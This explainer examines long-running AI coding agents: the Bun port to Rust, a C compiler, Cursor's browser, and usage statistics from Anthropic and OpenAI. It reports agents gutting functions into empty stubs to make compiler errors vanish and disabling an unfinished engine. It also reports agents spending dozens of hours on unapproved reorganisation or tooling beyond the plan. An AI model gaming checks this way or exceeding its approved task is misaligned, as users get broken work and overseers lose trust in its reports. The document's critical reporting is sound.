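At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as their task list. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the errors along with the functions' code. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

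The agents then worked on Bun's existing tests. In the two days after the first full run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The port was finished when every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. The agents hadn't deleted or skipped any tests, and the Linux suite alone made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

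The agents read 77.9 billion tokens, of which 72 billion (92%) came from the cache. Without caching, the bill would have been far higher than $165,000.

### What the tests proved

A compiler and a port suit long unattended work because someone else has already defined much of the correct result. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and checked the program's behavior, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions, and the agents didn't have to rely on tests of their own. When a test failed, the agents could also compare their work with the original Zig code, much as Carlini's agents could compare theirs with GCC.

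Osmani gives another example from Anthropic, in which Claude spent a few days writing a Boltzmann solver, a program that cosmologists use to model the early universe. Its results came within 1% of those from CLASS, an established program for the same calculations. A design tool built from scratch has no such reference to be checked against. Tests can check that a button moves a shape, but not whether designers would find the tool pleasant to use.

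Bun's unusually large test suite still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, and reports that his team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost identical in Zig and Rust. In Zig, the line checked a result and updated a record of changed files. Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, which removed the update too, so the feature worked in the test version but broke for users.

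In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test would have caught the error only if its author had thought to use that many files.

Passing tests also couldn't show that the code was secure. About 4% of it is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust doesn't enforce all its usual memory rules. Since the merge, Bun's team has run 11 rounds of security review with another Anthropic product and tested parts of the program with a constant stream of generated inputs, which has led to about 15 further fixes.

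Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of the program. Millions of people have run it without obvious trouble, which is good evidence for the features that Claude Code uses but weaker evidence for the rest of Bun.

Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, worries about developers skipping these later checks. He warns that passing tests can make an autonomous project look finished when it usually isn't.

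### Cursor's browser

A browser also has public standards to follow, and Lin put the text of several in the project for the agents to consult. The agents could take screenshots of pages and compare them with reference images. Once a run began, Lin could stop it but not redirect it.

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 with a video and a link to the code. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code didn't compile. The latest version at the time produced 34 errors, and none of the previous 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor hadn't identified a working version or explained how to reproduce the video. The blogger conceded that Cursor never claimed to have a finished browser, but argued that its announcement gave that impression.

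Lin later told Willison that he had allowed small errors on purpose, because the agents would spend too much time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. He said errors appeared at a steady rate and agents usually fixed them within a few commits.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose the project contained an average of five unfixed errors at a time, scattered at random. About 0.7% of versions would have no errors (e⁻⁵), and someone who tried 100 independent versions would have about an even chance of finding one. Even if the agents fixed every error promptly, the project might never compile. To get a usable browser, someone has to halt new work long enough for the agents to clear the remaining errors.

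By 23 January, Lin could show the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, though a little slowly. It did not run JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because an agent had disabled the unfinished engine. Agents had also used existing software for parts of the page layout, although Cursor described the browser as built from scratch. Lin said his instructions never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. He added that he never meant the browser for everyday use, only as a way to study how large groups of agents work together.

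A screen from the demonstration shows one group of agents that had been running for nearly 46 hours. Its workers had finished 232 tasks and had 111 in progress, but none of its nine planners had finished.

Four days later, Willison described a different browser project, in which an engineer working with one agent produced a solid basic renderer in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with over a million in FastRender. The two programs have different features, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast shows that the number of lines or agents is a poor measure of the result.

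### What Cursor's customers reported

Cursor gives the running times of its three early examples but doesn't describe how well the results worked. Customers who replied in the thread gave more detail, and several had stopped their agents by hand.

One customer wanted to replace the system that controlled a website's appearance, which involved 339 style files, but ended the run after 30 hours because the agent was "just self improving its own tooling unnecessarily". Another customer asked for a feature to recognise workouts. The agent wrote decent code in the first seven hours, then spent more than 30 hours reorganising the project, which wasn't in the approved plan. The customer stopped the run after more than 48 hours and kept only the early work.

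A third customer gave an agent the small job of adding link previews. It built the basic feature in three commits, then made 96 more to deal with unusual web addresses. After three hours the feature still didn't fully work. In a fourth case, the agent finished the first stage of its plan and rechecked it about 70 times without starting the second.

Users were happier with some other runs. One agent ran for over 80 hours and added about 183,000 lines, most of them tests. Its user liked the direction of the product but wanted to have to intervene less. The customer with the workout app was satisfied with a smaller job that had a three-hour limit, but thought an ordinary cloud agent would probably have been enough.

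These replies don't measure how often long runs fail, because people with a complaint may be more likely to post in a feedback thread. But they do show that a long running time can be a sign of trouble, as with the workout job, which ran longer than any example in Cursor's own list.

| Run | Completion condition | What ended the run | Outside check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex design tool | Checks and a demonstration set out in the specification | Not stated | None reported | OpenAI |
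| Jobs by Cursor's early testers | An approved plan | Not stated | None reported | Cursor |
| Cursor customer's workout feature | Success criteria in an approved plan | The customer stopped it | None reported | Cursor |
| FastRender browser | A judge agent's decision after each cycle | Not stated | Failed builds, then a successful demonstration | embedding-shapes; Willison |
| C compiler | None | Carlini published after two weeks and planned further work | Lattner's review of the code | Carlini; Willison |
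| Bun port | All existing tests pass on three operating systems | Sumner merged the code | Rust version found in Claude Code | Sumner; Willison |

### How long agents usually work

Most people use agents for much shorter stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including interactive Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own agents. It timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

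The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only about one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of new users, or a return from holiday projects to ordinary work, may explain the decline. The 25-hour Codex run was about 33 times as long as a 45-minute turn.

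However, the turn lengths come only from interactive Claude Code sessions, and Carlini's script ran Claude Code without an interactive window. The figures would therefore omit many of the longest background jobs. They measure how long people leave an agent alone during a conversation, not how long scheduled or scripted agents run.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

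That interpretation is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. If their turns last longer, they also have more time to interrupt each one. New users had to approve actions by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in another 12% it needed a password or other access. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). An agent working overnight would have to do without this help unless its owner had provided the information in advance.

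A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study doesn't repeat the measurements of turn length, and it excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

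The approval figures are probably out of date too. Auto mode has since become the default on most plans, so a new user's agent may now start with more freedom than an experienced user chose to give theirs in January. Even before then, Anthropic found that 62% of users had at least once bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI researchers ran with agents over the previous six months, among those estimated to take a person four to eight hours, involved at least one human intervention. The estimate doesn't measure how long the agent ran. These researchers also use agents far more heavily than most customers do.

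The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents failed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Some interventions may have been small corrections the agent didn't need. If the agent did need the correction, an unattended job would have had to wait for someone to make it.

### What running time leaves out

Companies choose which runs to publish. If a vendor tried 20 day-long jobs and accurately described only the best one, readers would learn what its agents could do but not how often they did it. Osmani repeats Anthropic's report that an earlier model coded for more than 30 hours and produced an 11,000-line chat app, but he doesn't give the number of attempts. Carlini gives more information because he had tried the compiler project with every model in the Claude 4 series. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test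 suites but couldn't compile any large real programs.

The published tasks aren't typical. Few teams have a test suite with over a million checks or an established program to compare their work against, and few would spend $165,000 on an experiment. Sumner and Carlini also work for Anthropic, which makes the model. They know its behavior better than most customers do, and Sumner had access to a version before its release.

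A run's elapsed time includes waiting. Sumner forgot to pay for faster storage on the server he was renting, so a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. A faster server would have shortened the project without changing the agents' capability. A faster model also shortens a run. If an agent spends four hours of a ten-hour job waiting for tests, a model that works 2.5 times as fast, as one version of Claude Opus 4.6 does, cuts the other six hours to 2.4 and the total to 6.4.

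Using many agents at once confuses the comparison further. Two thousand agents working for a week add up to 14,000 agent-days, or about 38 years, but no agent had to remember anything for 38 years. The C compiler's agents ran for at most

16 × 14 × 24 = 5,376 hours

between them. Spread over nearly 2,000 sessions, that comes to about 2.7 hours each. The project lasted two weeks because the tests and saved notes allowed a new session to continue where an old one had stopped. As evidence that one agent can keep to a plan for a long time, OpenAI's 25-hour run is stronger than either of the much larger projects.

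According to Osmani, the number of connected steps a model can plan and carry out depends mostly on the model, while how long a process runs depends mostly on the harness. For example, a simple script can keep restarting a weak model for a month.

Some vendors could easily collect more complete figures. Cursor hosts its long-running agents on its own servers, so it could take every run from one month that lasted more than a day and publish how many finished, how many hit a limit and how many the customer stopped. It could also report how much of the code customers merged and how much of the merged code was still in use a month later.
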